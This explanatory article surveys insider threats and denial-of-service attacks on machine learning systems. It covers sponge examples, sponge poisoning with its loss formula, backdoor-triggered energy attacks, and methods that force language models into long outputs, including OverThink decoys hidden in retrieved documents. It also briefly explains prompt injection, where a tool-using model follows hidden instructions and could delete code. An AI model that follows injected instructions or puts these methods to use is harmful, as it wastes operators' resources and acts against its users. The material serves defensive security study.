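# Insider threats and denial-of-service attacks on machine learning systems

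## The two threats, and where a machine learning system is exposed to them

An insider threat is the danger that someone with legitimate access to an organisation's systems will harm it. A denial-of-service (DoS) attack stops or degrades a service for its legitimate users. Both threats are much older than the machine learning industry. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists "denial of use" alongside the theft and alteration of information, with examples ranging from crashing a system to firing a bullet into a computer. It also connects the two threats, noting that the intruder on a shared machine may be "an otherwise legitimate user".

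A machine learning system is software in which a model does part of the work. The model learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules that programmers wrote line by line. This learning process, called training, sets the model's internal numbers, or weights. Running the trained model on an input to get an output is called inference.

Textbooks sort security failures into breaches of confidentiality, integrity and availability. An insider can cause any of them. Denial of service is an attack on availability, the property that a system gives usable answers when its users need them. A model can therefore be unavailable even when it answers promptly. *Security and Privacy*, a chapter of a Carnegie Mellon textbook, counts a content filter that flags every picture, or none, as an availability failure.

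### Insiders

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in *Defining Insider Threats*, defines an insider as anyone who has or once had authorised access to, or knowledge of, an organisation's resources. This includes contractors, vendors, repair staff and people who have left the organisation.

Some insiders are malicious. They act for gain or over a grievance, like an engineer who deletes code so that the business cannot run. Others are careless. They ignore reminders to install security patches, or mistype an address and send a confidential document to a competitor. CISA calls the first negligence, because the person knows the rule and disregards it, and the second an accident. A compromised insider is someone whose access an outsider has taken over. Typically, an employee opens an infected attachment, and the attacker then works under the employee's name. CISA classes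 opening the attachment as an accident, but Alger (2026), in Security Magazine, quotes a security vendor's chief executive who lists "compromised" separately. That seems the better scheme, because it is the outsider who does the harm.

It is less settled whether a program can be an insider. CISA's definition refers to persons. The agency revised its guide to insider threats on 9 September 2026, and according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*, the new material on AI covers its use to manipulate or deceive but does not assess its role in insider incidents more broadly. In SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar*, Rex Booth, the security chief of the software company SailPoint, also counts machine accounts and AI agents inside a company as insiders. An agent is a model that runs in a loop, calls tools and acts on other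 systems. Booth is right as far as access is concerned, since an agent with a login has the same access that makes an employee dangerous. It is harder to say what "malicious" or "careless" would mean for an agent.

### Three ways to deny a service

The crudest method is flooding. In a common variant, the attacker sends a server masses of small packets, whose contents hardly matter, and the server must check whether any program is waiting for each one and respond. When the packets come from many machines at once, the attack is distributed (DDoS). Cloudflare (2026), which runs a large network for filtering such traffic, reports that it stopped 18.2 million network-level attacks in the third quarter of 2026. About 98% stayed under one gigabit per second, which the company says is still more than enough to overwhelm a server.

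A worst-case attack depends on the content of the input. *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks* (Crosby and Wallach, 2003) describes such an attack on the hash table, a structure found in almost all software. A hash table stores each item in one of many buckets, chosen by a short calculation on the item. With normal data the buckets stay nearly empty, so storing *n* items takes time proportional to *n*. If an attacker chooses items that all land in the same bucket, the program may have to scan everything already there before each insertion, and the total time then grows with *n*².

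Crosby and Wallach produced such items for the programming language Perl by searching for short strings whose hash value is zero. They found 46 in half an hour of computing. Any chain of these strings also hashes to zero, so joining them three at a time gave 46³, or about 97,000, colliding inputs of 24 characters each. Perl needed almost two hours to load a set of colliding strings, compared with two seconds for strings built to collide in a different version of the language. They also attacked Bro, a program that watches networks for intruders, using less bandwidth than a dial-up modem. After six minutes, Bro was dropping up to 71% of its traffic. The attack did little harm to Squid, a web cache, which took 14.57 minutes instead of 10.55 to process the hostile requests. Programs can prevent the attack by using a better family of hash functions, which is provably secure against it and runs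 about as fast.

The third target is the victim's budget. Cloud platforms can start more copies of a program as demand rises, so a flood of requests that would once have taken a site offline now leaves it running but increases the bill. Kelly, Glavin and Barrett (2021), in *Denial of Wallet*, analysed this for pay-as-you-go computing and defined it as forced financial exhaustion. A personal blog post, hamy.xyz's *How this Developer’s Side Project racked up a $100k Cloud Bill*, describes what looks like a case. Someone repeatedly downloaded a 3.44-megabyte audio file from a hobby site, perhaps 55 million times by the blogger's estimate. At the host's rate of $55 per 100 gigabytes, roughly 190 terabytes of traffic came to $104,500. How often this happens is unknown, and *A Comprehensive Review of Denial of Wallet Attacks in Serverless Architectures* (2025) lists the lack of real-world data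 as an open problem.

### Who can reach what

*Security and Privacy* uses the example of an image-sharing site where one model detects violent images and a language model checks the text in images. The same example can show who has access to a machine learning system at each stage of its life.

The exposure begins with the site's training data, which mixes a public collection of violent images, pictures labelled by the site's moderators, and pictures that several users have reported. Staff with access to the labelling tool, strangers who contribute to the public collection, and anyone with an account that can report pictures can therefore influence the model. Poisoning means tampering with training data or training updates to change the resulting model. A poisoner may want to make the model useless, which is a slow form of denial of service, or to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that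 appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. The known cases are mostly unsophisticated. In 2015 an antivirus company alleged that a competitor had uploaded harmless files to a shared portal as viruses to make the company's product raise false alarms.

Fewer people can reach the training run. They include the engineers who write the code, the administrators of the machines and, indirectly, the suppliers of software libraries or pre-trained models. Chen and Babar (2022), in *Security for Machine Learning-based Software Systems*, warn that shared libraries and pre-trained models let an attack spread easily from one system to the next. Someone with access at this stage could stall the run, spoil it or plant a backdoor. For models that learn continuously, Papernot (2018), in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, proposes that the operator test each updated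 model on data held back from training and discard it if its performance has shifted too much. This forces an attacker to work gradually, but it would do little against a backdoor that leaves ordinary performance unchanged.

Training produces a file of weights, and anyone who has the file can run the model. Researchers, operations staff and the cloud host may all have access to it. Deleting or altering the file disrupts the service at once, but copying it can go unnoticed because the service keeps running as normal. Papernot mentions an insider leak as one way a secret model can become public. Outsiders can also query a model many times and train an imitation on its answers.

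Operators give a language model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions in plain text placed before every conversation. An employee who has permission to edit it can change how the model behaves for every user without any training, including making it refuse requests or misbehave. Users normally aren't allowed to change the system prompt, but they often manage to read it. For example, when OpenAI introduced custom applications built on ChatGPT, many of their prompts soon leaked.

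The next stage is serving, where the system schedules many users' requests on shared processors. Outsiders have more access here than at any other stage. On the image site, an attacker could upload pictures in bulk to keep the moderation model busy while one violent image stays online.

Some models can also use tools, such as a command line, a shop or an email account. Anyone whose text reaches such a model may be able to act through it. In a prompt injection attack, the attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. The permissions that the operator gave the model determine what the attacker can disrupt. If the model has access to a command line, the attacker could delete a company's code.

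### Why equal requests have unequal costs

A language model handles text in tokens, units that are often parts of words, and providers usually bill by the token. To write an answer, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program chooses one, appends it to the text, and repeats the calculation for the next token. The loop ends when the model produces a stop token, which marks the end of its output, or reaches a limit set by the operator.

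The requests "What is the capital of France?" and "Write out every number up to 5,000" are about equally long, but a model can answer the first in a handful of steps, while the second takes ten thousand or more if the model complies.

A rough formula shows where the cost goes. Let the request have *n* tokens and the answer *m*. The model can process the request in one pass, because all of it is there from the start, but each token of the answer takes a pass of its own. Every such pass has a fixed cost *a* for going through the weights, plus a small cost *b* for each token already in the text. The answer then costs about

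*a*·*m* + *b*·(*n*·*m* + *m*²/2).

The operator can measure the input length *n* when a request arrives, but can't know the output length *m* until the model stops generating. Capping *m* limits the damage from an attack, but it also truncates responses for legitimate customers who want a long document.

This resembles the hash table attack, but it calls for a different defence. Crosby and Wallach distinguish work that needs a lot of computation because someone chose a poor algorithm from work that needs it by nature, such as certain decryption steps. Replacing the algorithm fixes the first kind. Generating a long answer is the second kind, since the customer pays for the text.

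If machine learning changes insider threats and denial-of-service attacks, it probably does so through a few features of its design. One is that the computing resources needed for a prediction can depend on the input. This is less true of image classifiers, because most do nearly the same arithmetic for every picture of a given size, though researchers have built inputs called sponge examples that increase the resources a single prediction uses.

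A machine learning model's behaviour comes from data and cannot be read like source code. An auditor who suspects an employee of tampering with a program can compare yesterday's version with today's, line by line. This doesn't work for a model, because two versions may differ in nearly every weight and a human cannot interpret any single difference.

The last feature is that much of the system's value is in its weights, which can be copied. This feature distinguishes machine learning systems least from ordinary software, because companies have always had source code and customer lists that could be stolen. Still, weights store the result of an expensive training run in files that work on any suitable computer. An attack that involved none of these features would have worked the same way against a payroll database, even if the victim was an AI company.

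### Security as a systems question

Academic work on attacking models long concentrated on adversarial examples, inputs altered so slightly that a person sees no change but the model gives a wrong answer. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, argue that this focus is misplaced. With full access to deployed systems that had millions of users, they found that much cruder attacks were more probable and just as hard to stop. The weakness was often outside the models, in the program logic that combined their outputs. If one model failed to stop an invalid input, the next acted on data it was never meant to handle. Improving each model's accuracy would not have fixed that. They name no product and give no counts, so readers cannot check how often such faults occur, but the argument fits the access map above, where most of the ways into a system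 are through people, files and permissions.

Their remedy starts with a threat model, a statement of who might attack a system, what they can reach, what they want and what resources an attack would take. To assess those resources, they use Saltzer and Schroeder's "work factor", which compares the effort needed to defeat a protection with the attacker's resources. The 1975 example is a four-letter password, which has 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities. That is a decent barrier against someone typing guesses at a terminal, but a machine that tries a million per second would exhaust them in less than half a second. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that the work factor applies "only imperfectly" to computers, because attackers mostly get in through an error or an accident, and it is hard to estimate how long they will have to wait for one.

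Evtimov and colleagues aim to design systems in which a small effort by the defender forces a disproportionately large one on the attacker. They have some evidence that this can work. Even attackers who knew every component and all the weights seldom succeeded on the first attempt, so locking a user out after several suspicious inputs gives a system considerable protection.

For denial of service, the principle is easier to apply than Saltzer and Schroeder feared, since the resources used by both attacker and victim can be measured. Studies often report an amplification factor, which is the work or cost that the attack imposes on the victim divided by a baseline that each study defines. The principle is much less useful against insiders, because a lockout or a password doesn't hinder an employee with valid access. Two other principles in the 1975 paper make insider attacks harder: every user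 and program should have the least privilege that the job requires, and where possible access should require two keys held by two people, so that no single breach of trust is enough. Insiders can also make attacks easier for everyone else. Evtimov and colleagues point out that publishing a model's weights allows strictly stronger attacks, because an attacker who has them can calculate which changes to an input will mislead the model instead of finding them by trial. A leak by an insider would have the same effect.

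Checking inputs is a routine defence for ordinary software, but it is harder for models. A web form can strip out the characters that would let a visitor inject commands into a database, whereas it is often unclear what counts as an invalid input to a model. For example, a driving system should ignore a picture of a stop sign on a billboard, but the standard image collections do not label printed signs separately from real ones. Developers can train a second model to check inputs, but that model is probably open to the same tricks. Requests for long answers are also hard to screen, since an honest customer and an attacker may send the same words.

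Machine learning systems can also be slower to patch than ordinary software, where engineers release a fix as soon as they have one. Evtimov and colleagues saw systems in which later code relied on a model's outputs being distributed in a particular way, or worked on stored outputs of the old model. Engineers then had to run the old and new models side by side until the new one had processed enough data, and known vulnerabilities stayed open for long periods. Evtimov and colleagues advise leaving the model alone and surrounding it with separate defences that can be changed quickly. That advice predates commercial chatbots, whose operators can respond faster by rewriting the system prompt. This takes only minutes, and any employee with permission to edit the prompt can do it.

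## Sponge examples: inputs that make one prediction cost far more

Crosby and Wallach slowed programs down by choosing what went into a hash table. Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues did something similar to neural networks in *Sponge Examples* (2020). They observed that two inputs of the same size can take very different amounts of time and energy to process, and searched for inputs that took the most of both, which they called sponge examples. The models and hardware they tested are now several generations old, so their measurements are out of date, but later work still builds on the two mechanisms they described.

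### Searching for expensive inputs

Shumailov and colleagues considered three attackers. The first knows the model's design and weights. The second knows nothing about the model's internals but can send unlimited queries and measure how long each takes or how much energy it uses. The third, a blind attacker, has to build sponge examples on another model and hope they also work on the target.

For text, the researchers used a genetic algorithm, a trial-and-error method modelled on breeding. It starts with a pool of random strings and scores each one by how much computation the model needs to process it. The highest-scoring tenth become parents. The program joins the left part of one parent to the right part of another, changes some words at random, and scores the results. The main experiments used a pool of 1,000 strings and ran for 1,000 rounds. An attacker with inside access could base the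 score on the estimated number of operations, while an outsider used the measured time or energy.

For images, the researchers also tried a direct calculation. An attacker who has the network's weights can work out how each pixel affects the activations, the numbers that the network's internal units pass on, and adjust the pixels to make those numbers larger. The researchers did not use this method on text, because nobody can change a letter by a tiny amount.

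The targets were a language model on three comprehension tasks, several models that translate from English, and seven image classifiers. The models ran on an Intel server processor, a GeForce 1080 Ti graphics card, and a simulator of a chip built only for neural networks.

### Text that grows inside the model

One mechanism exploits the way models split text into tokens. Shumailov and colleagues give the example of "Athazagoraphobia", a 16-character word that a common English dictionary of word parts splits into four tokens: "ath", "az", "agor" and "aphobia". A single typing error, "Athazagoraphpbia", raises the count to seven. The string "A/h/z/g/r/p/p/i/" also has 16 characters but becomes 16 tokens, because no dictionary entry covers more than one of its characters.

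These models are transformers, which use a step called attention to relate each token to every other. The computation this step needs grows with the square of the number of tokens. If the same amount of text splits into 16 tokens instead of 4, attention needs 16² = 256 comparisons instead of 4² = 16, a 16-fold increase. Work done once per token rises only fourfold.

Sponge examples raise total energy use by much less when the text is short. On a task of judging whether a sentence is grammatical, sponge examples of size 15, about the length of the word above, used 11% more energy on the graphics card than natural text. At size 50 they used about twice as much. The energy needed to run the model on any input probably makes up most of the total at these lengths.

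Translation was far more vulnerable because a translator, like a chatbot, generates its output one token at a time. At size 15, sponge examples made two English-to-German translators use 28 and 31 times as much energy as natural text and take 24 and 26 times as long. The factor of about 30 in the paper's abstract comes from these results. An English-to-French translator used only 4.3 times as much energy. Since the inputs were equally short, most of the increase for German presumably came from longer output. Attacks that make current chatbots give very long answers work the same way. Longer output does not easily explain why energy use rose 27-fold at size 50 on a task of working out what a pronoun refers to, since the final answer in that task is short.

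An earlier abstract, still online in the University of Cambridge's *Sponge Examples* talk announcement, reported increases of 10 to 200 times. The revised paper reports increases ranging from almost nothing to about 30 times in its main experiments. The increase depends on the task, so a single figure is useful only if the task is named.

On the pronoun task, random strings took up to 13.5 times as much energy to process as natural text, so an attacker can do some damage by sending noise, without any search. The blind attacker did much worse than the informed one. Sponge examples bred on one English-to-German translator raised time and energy by factors of 26 to 43 on that translator, depending on the hardware, but only by factors of 1.6 to 3.3 on three others.

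### The Azure translator test

Shumailov and colleagues then attacked a commercial service, Microsoft's Azure translator, without knowing anything about its design. They fixed the input at 50 characters and evolved strings, selecting them only by response time. Each of the four runs made about 25,000 queries, using a pool of 500 strings for 50 rounds. Natural text took 1 millisecond on average, while the slowest sponge examples took about 6 seconds, 6,000 times as long. Some translations were thousands of characters long.

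This comparison sets the slowest response the search found against an average for ordinary text, which makes the factor as large as it can be. The 1-millisecond baseline is also oddly low, since the translators that Shumailov and colleagues ran on their own graphics card took between 53 and 253 milliseconds for natural sentences. Azure may have had much faster machines, but the researchers also suspected that it stored earlier translations and returned them without recomputing. If the baseline included stored answers, 1 millisecond is not the time it takes to translate a sentence. Compared with the times for their own translators, 6 seconds would be a factor of roughly 25 to 110, which is closer to the rest of their results.

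Azure's own reported times confirmed the delay. Shumailov and colleagues could observe only response time, not energy use, and they sent requests one at a time, at night, to limit the disruption. The test therefore showed that an outsider could find very slow requests for a commercial service, but not whether they would have slowed down anyone else's translations. Storing answers weakens the attack, because a service may need almost no computation to answer a sponge example it has seen before. Shumailov and colleagues told Microsoft about the problem, and in a joint effort they added sponge examples to the public catalogue of attacks on AI systems that MITRE, a US research organisation, runs.

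### Images and the missing zeros

Image classifiers usually crop or scale every picture to one size and return one label, so neither the input nor the output can grow. Sponge attacks on them instead rely on activation sparsity, the share of activations that are exactly zero.

Many networks pass each activation through a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Multiplying by zero contributes nothing to the result, so some specialised chips skip it. *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (Cinà, Demontis and colleagues, 2022) cites a chip design whose engineers found that an average of 44% of operations involved a zero, and halved energy use by skipping them. The chip loses that saving when an image produces few zeros.

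In Shumailov and colleagues' tests, energy use rose by only 1 to 3% over natural images on a simulated chip, and the difference was too small to observe reliably on graphics cards. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) explains that hardware matters because the standard software for graphics cards generally does not skip scattered zeros, so it does the multiplications whatever the image looks like.

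Müller and Quiring (2024), in *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks*, found that the elaborate search was also unnecessary. They noticed that the images it produced were mostly flat areas of one colour, and worked out why these leave so few zeros. An early layer of an image network slides small pattern detectors across the picture, and on a flat area their outputs are all close to zero. Batch normalisation then rescales and shifts these outputs, more often upwards than downwards in the networks they examined. Because the outputs are so close together, even a slight upward shift makes nearly all of them positive, and ReLU leaves positive values unchanged. A busy picture produces outputs spread widely on both sides of zero, so the same shift turns only a few negative outputs positive, and ReLU sets the remaining negative ones to zero.

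An attacker can therefore make a flat image by drawing every pixel from a very narrow range of brightness, which takes almost no time. The earlier methods needed between 23 and 136 minutes per image on Müller and Quiring's machines. On ResNet-18, a common image classifier, 59% of the activations after ReLU were non-zero for natural photographs, 67% for both older kinds of sponge example and 71% for the flat images. On the larger DenseNet-201, the older methods did better, with 55% and 56% against 53% for the flat images. Searching a photo collection for the flat-looking pictures that left the fewest zeros worked about as well and took less than ten seconds per image.

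This makes the attack much easier but not much more harmful. Müller and Quiring counted activations and did not measure energy use. In the original experiments, a rise in activation density from 60 to 69% on ResNet-18 increased energy use by only about 3%. Filtering out flat images would be a poor defence, since photographs of the sky or underwater life look much the same.

### What a cost limit does to honest users

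Shumailov and colleagues propose limiting the time or energy each prediction can use. Before launch, the operator measures how much the model uses on natural inputs and chooses a cut-off. If a prediction exceeds the cut-off, the system stops it and returns an error message. Many services already limit the number of requests per user, but those limits don't catch sponge examples, which increase the time or energy per prediction without increasing the number of requests.

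The cut-off is hard to choose. If an operator sets it so that 99.9% of ordinary requests pass, a service with a million honest requests a day would turn away a thousand of them. The people affected would mostly be those whose text splits into many tokens, such as a chemist pasting in the names of compounds, a bad typist, or someone writing in a language that the dictionary covers poorly. Gu and colleagues survey such limits, which they call "work budgets", and warn that they make a service less useful and less fair.

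The operator could instead set the limit at the slowest honest request on record. That spares nearly all honest users, but an attacker can then learn how much each request is allowed to use. If the slowest honest request uses ten times the average energy, each sponge example can still use that much, and the operator has already spent the energy when the error message goes out, though this is still better than thirty times the average.

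A limit's effect also depends on what it caps. Gu and colleagues distinguish capping the work that enters a compute-intensive stage from capping the results that leave it. If a translator generates 5,000 characters and then shows the user only the first 500, the limit saves no computation.

A self-driving car has to detect what is in front of it, so an error message is no use. For such systems, Shumailov and colleagues recommend hardware that can handle the worst case and a fallback, such as slowing to a stop in the lane. A genetic algorithm can find demanding inputs, but it can't guarantee that it has found the most demanding one. Gu and colleagues therefore reserve the term "worst case" for a maximum that someone has proved or established by exhaustive checking. A system sized for the most demanding sponge example found so far may still receive an input that exceeds its capacity.

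### Sponge poisoning

All the attacks described so far need a new malicious input for each energy-intensive prediction. Cinà and colleagues moved the attack to training, so that the finished model wastes energy on every input, including those from honest users. They call this sponge poisoning. The attacker might be a contractor hired to train the model, or a participant in federated learning, where many parties use their own data to compute changes to a shared model.

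Training normally adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures the model's errors. On a small share of the training examples, the poisoner substitutes a different goal:

loss − *λ* · *E*,

where *E* estimates how many activations are non-zero and *λ* sets how much that counts against accuracy. Lowering this quantity means making few errors while keeping as many units active as possible.

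Counting non-zero activations exactly would not work, because the count jumps from 0 to 1 and gives the training procedure no slope to follow. Cinà and colleagues replaced it with a smooth approximation. Each activation *φ* contributes

*φ*² / (*φ*² + *σ*),

where *σ* is a small constant. With *σ* = 0.0001, an activation of 0 contributes 0, and an activation of 0.1 contributes 0.01/0.0101, or about 0.99. An activation of 10 contributes hardly any more than that, so the model gains nothing by making activations large. This was important. When they tried the measure from the original sponge paper, which rewards size, energy use mostly fell slightly, and in one case accuracy collapsed from 77% to 19%.

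They tested two image networks on three image datasets, using the same chip simulator as Shumailov and colleagues. The poisoned models used 1.12 to 1.57 times as much energy as clean ones, and their accuracy either improved or fell by no more than about 2.5 percentage points. Applying the altered goal to 5% of the training examples worked about as well as applying it to 15%.

This attack can at most cancel the energy saved by skipping zeros, and in the most affected case it nearly did. The clean model used 63% of the energy it would have used without skipping zeros, and poisoning raised this to 98%. Poisoning could therefore have raised the model's energy use to at most 1/0.63, or about 1.6, times its clean level. On hardware that does not skip zeros, there is no saving to cancel.

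How much control the attacker needs is unclear. Cinà and colleagues argue that a few updates are enough, but they ran their experiments in a single training loop that applied the altered goal to a share of the examples. They did not test an attacker who can supply data but cannot change the training procedure, and left that case to future work. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2025) classifies the method as needing full control of training. That seems right when training is outsourced. In federated learning, the server averages the attacker's updates with those of many honest participants, which might dilute the effect, and experiments in a single training loop cannot show whether it does.

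Customers are unlikely to notice the poisoning if they check only accuracy. Checking energy is of limited help, because the clean models ranged from 63 to 77% on the same measure, and a customer who has never trained a clean version doesn't know what figure to expect. An attacker can also lower *λ* to stay under an energy limit written into the contract. The cut-off from the previous section would fail here because the operator would set it too high after measuring ordinary inputs on the poisoned model.

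Reversing the sign of *λ* and training further reduces energy use. In one case it fell from 98 to 56%, with a loss of one percentage point in accuracy, but in another it fell only from 96 to 91%, with a loss of three points. Cinà and colleagues found that a proper repair takes about as much computation as training a new model, so they advise discarding the poisoned one. This is a problem for customers who outsourced training because they could not afford the computation. *Sponge Attacks on Sensing AI* (2025), which applies the attack to models that interpret sensor data, proposes pruning, the removal of weights that contribute little, as a defence.

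### What work from 2025 and 2026 adds

Newer attacks on energy use are harder to notice or need less access to training. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues list a 2025 attack that plants a backdoor in an image classifier, so that it has fewer zero activations only when a trigger appears in the picture. Someone measuring energy on ordinary inputs would see nothing unusual. Another method in their survey, SkipSponge, alters a model's weights after training, so anyone who can edit the weight file can carry out the attack.

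Other researchers have looked for systems in which the resources needed for a prediction vary more than in an image classifier. In *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs*, Raptis and Stratigopoulos (2026) chose spiking neural networks, which pass on brief pulses and use almost no energy when nothing fires. These networks run on special chips and suit battery-powered sensors. Inputs tailored one at a time raised the number of operations 1.5 to 2.6 times, and the network kept its original answer in at least 98% of cases. Computing such an input for every sensor reading is impractical, so the researchers also built a single fixed pattern that an attacker could inject into everything the sensor records, for example through a compromised driver. This pattern raised the number of operations by only 9 to 24% and lowered accuracy by 5.6 to 10.4 percentage points, which an operator might well notice.

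They estimated energy use from the published energy per operation of Intel's Loihi chip rather than measuring it. By this estimate, the fixed pattern would drain an extra 7 watt-hours a year from a gesture-recognition device that makes one prediction per second. A 7-watt light bulb uses that much in an hour. This could matter for a sensor meant to run for years on a small battery, but it would not for most other devices.

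Object detectors give attackers more opportunity to slow a prediction. A detector proposes many overlapping boxes around possible objects and then compares them to remove duplicates. In common versions, the computation for this step grows roughly with the square of the number of boxes. Gu and colleagues describe an attack named Groundswell that raises the number of boxes from 101 to about 19,000, a factor of 188. The total time per image rises from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds, a factor of only 2.7, because the comparison is just one part of the computation. At that setting the detector also finds only 18% of the objects it found before, which is a more serious problem for a driver than the delay. At a weaker setting, the detector still finds 64% of the objects and takes 24 milliseconds per image.

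Such attacks may not work outside the laboratory. Gu and colleagues report that Monteuuis and colleagues independently evaluated four attacks on this step, using 15 detector models. The attacks did not carry over between versions or sizes of the same detector, so an attacker would have to know exactly which one the victim runs. Each of three defences removed the attacks' effect on the number of boxes left after the duplicate check.

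Language models could make activation sparsity more important again. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) reviews methods that speed these models up by skipping activations that contribute little. With suitable software, the time for the affected layers falls roughly in proportion to the share of activations skipped. An operator who plans capacity around that speedup would be relying on users to send inputs that leave enough activations to skip.

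## Forcing language models into long outputs, and whether other users are slowed

Most recent work on slowing language models focuses on lengthening the output, as the sponge examples for translators probably did. An attacker can do this by delaying the stop token. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so an attacker can also give them a needless problem to work through. Experiments published in 2026 gave conflicting results on whether one user's long answer delays other users' answers.

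### Delaying the stop token

If the stop token had the same probability *p* at every step, answers would average 1/*p* tokens. An attacker who made the stop token twenty times less likely, by lowering *p* from 0.5% to 0.025%, would raise the average from 200 tokens to 4,000, unless answers reached the operator's limit first. Real stop probabilities change from step to step, so this is a simplified picture of the attack.

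Someone who has the model's weights can search for a prompt that forces long outputs. A program calculates which changes to the prompt would make the stop token less likely, makes a promising one, and then repeats the process. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys such attacks. Engorgio (2024) suppresses the stop token, while LoopLLM (2025) searches for prompts that make the model repeat itself. Repetition tends to continue because each repeat makes the same words more likely the next time.

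Miao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Chatter Attack*, argue that searches of this kind are unreliable. The number of possible outputs grows exponentially with length, and the model picks each token partly at random, so one unexpected token can make the answer diverge from the one the attacker planned. When they re-tested Engorgio on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, it lengthened the average answer by a factor of 1.3 to 3.4, depending on the model. However, they were comparing it with their own attack, and more careful tuning might improve Engorgio's results.

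### Giving a reasoning model needless work

Reasoning models often write a lot even about simple problems, and tend to write more when a problem has no solution. OverThink, which Kumar and colleagues published in 2025, hides a decoy problem in material the model retrieves to answer a user's question. The model then works on the decoy as well as the question.

Miao and colleagues re-tested four versions of OverThink on three open models and three sets of maths problems. Average output ranged from about half to about seven times its normal length. On GSM8K, accuracy stayed above 90% with every version, so users would have noticed little apart from any delay or higher bill. The re-test may understate the attack's effect, because OverThink relies on retrieved documents and these maths problems were self-contained.

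ThinkTrap, which Li and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in 2026, searches for prompts that make a model produce long outputs, without needing access to its weights. Text is hard to search because there is nothing halfway between two tokens, so ThinkTrap represents the prompt as a point in a continuous space. It restricts the search to a few directions in that space and uses the target's responses to decide where to move next. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) say in *Inducing Overthink* that the resulting prompts are hard to read.

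Wang, Cao and colleagues wanted prompts that still look like ordinary questions. They took maths problems from SVAMP and GSM8K, which contain school arithmetic, and MATH, which contains competition problems. They split each problem into premises and a final question, then used a genetic algorithm to swap, delete and add premises or exchange the questions. The algorithm favoured versions that produced long answers with many words signalling hesitation or correction. Each search took about 60 queries. They attacked four reasoning models from 2025, using only the models' public interfaces.

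| Average output in tokens, normal → attacked | SVAMP | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 202 → 3,589 (17.8×) | 343 → 4,121 (12.0×) | 355 → 8,817 (24.8×) |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 634 → 5,447 (8.6×) | 765 → 4,082 (5.3×) | 3,618 → 13,007 (3.6×) |
| GPT-o3 | 239 → 3,346 (14.0×) | 367 → 1,405 (3.8×) | 416 → 1,618 (3.9×) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 455 → 594 (1.3×) | 530 → 987 (1.9×) | 2,889 → 12,147 (4.2×) |

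The paper's headline figure of 26.1 times compares the longest attacked answer with the longest normal answer for DeepSeek-R1 on MATH. The average increases also depend heavily on the baseline. In the table, the increase for DeepSeek-R1 on SVAMP is 17.8-fold, from an average of 202 tokens on unmodified problems. In a separate experiment that average was 685 tokens, which would make the increase about fivefold.

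Attackers can get much of the effect without searching for prompts. On MATH problems from which other researchers had already removed a necessary fact, DeepSeek-R1 wrote 4,323 tokens on average, about 12 times the normal length. Attackers can also save money by searching on a small model they run themselves. Wang, Cao and colleagues used the open model Qwen3-14B to find prompts that made SVAMP answers from the four larger target models 2.3 to 8.1 times as long.

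Miao and colleagues' attack, Chatter, targets only the opening of the answer, so it does not have to steer thousands of tokens. It searches for a short prefix that makes the model begin with an expression of doubt and keep referring back to that doubt. On a seven-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, GSM8K answers grew from 424 to 13,346 tokens, a factor of 31.5. On QwQ-32b, which already writes long answers, they grew only by a factor of 1.7 to 3.3. A version that does not require the model's weights reached a factor of 18.5 on the smaller model, but it still needs the probabilities of particular tokens to score prompts, and not every commercial service reveals them.

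Chatter is also easier to notice than OverThink. The smaller model's accuracy on another set of maths problems fell from 92.5% to 16.4%, mainly because many answers were cut off by the output limit before reaching a conclusion.

### Overthinking and unbounded drift

Zhang and colleagues classify these attacks by the text they produce. In overthinking, the output stays relevant to the task and the model can still stop normally, but much of the text is useless. In unbounded drift, the output no longer follows the task, or the normal stopping process has broken down, typically in a loop. They count OverThink and ThinkTrap as overthinking, and Engorgio and LoopLLM as drift. An answer can begin as overthinking and turn into drift, so they classify it by whatever mainly prolongs it.

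Distinguishing loops from overthinking is useful for defence because loops are easier to stop safely. A program can detect a loop by comparing the latest text with earlier text, and ending it deprives an honest user of almost nothing useful. Overthinking is harder to cut short because legitimate work on a difficult proof also involves hesitating, backtracking and checking steps.

### Who pays for the extra tokens

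A provider that offers a model free or for a flat subscription bears the cost of every needless token. Miao and colleagues suggest that a competitor might attack for this reason. Zhang and colleagues describe a case in which capacity ran out without an attacker. When DeepSeek released R1, heavy traffic and an underestimate of the cost of its reasoning used up the computing capacity and disrupted the service. Their source is a post on the website of Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, so this explanation is not well established.

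When customers pay by the token, an attacker using their own account pays for the attack. The provider earns money from the wasted text and loses only if the extra load delays other customers or forces it to buy more hardware.

When a company builds a public chatbot on another firm's metered model, visitors pay nothing, and the company pays for every token they cause the model to write. Running up this bill is denial of wallet, as with the audio file on the hobby site, except that here one short request can add a large charge.

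An attacker using OverThink may never send the model a request. They plant the decoy in a document, and whoever pays for the model that reads it, such as a user or the company running the application, also pays for the extra reasoning. Miao and colleagues add that a dishonest reseller of model access could insert text into customers' requests to lengthen the answers and raise the bill. An agent that calls tools can run up costs over many steps, even if no single answer is unusually long.

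### Why a long answer need not delay anyone else

Users experience two kinds of delay, and an attack can affect either one without the other. Time to first token is the wait between sending a request and receiving the first token of the answer, including any time in a queue. Time per output token is the average wait for each token after that.

Both depend on how the server uses memory. To generate a token, the model needs certain results, called keys and values, that it computed for every earlier token. The server stores them in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again at every step. The memory needed for each token is

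2 × layers × heads × head size × bytes per number,

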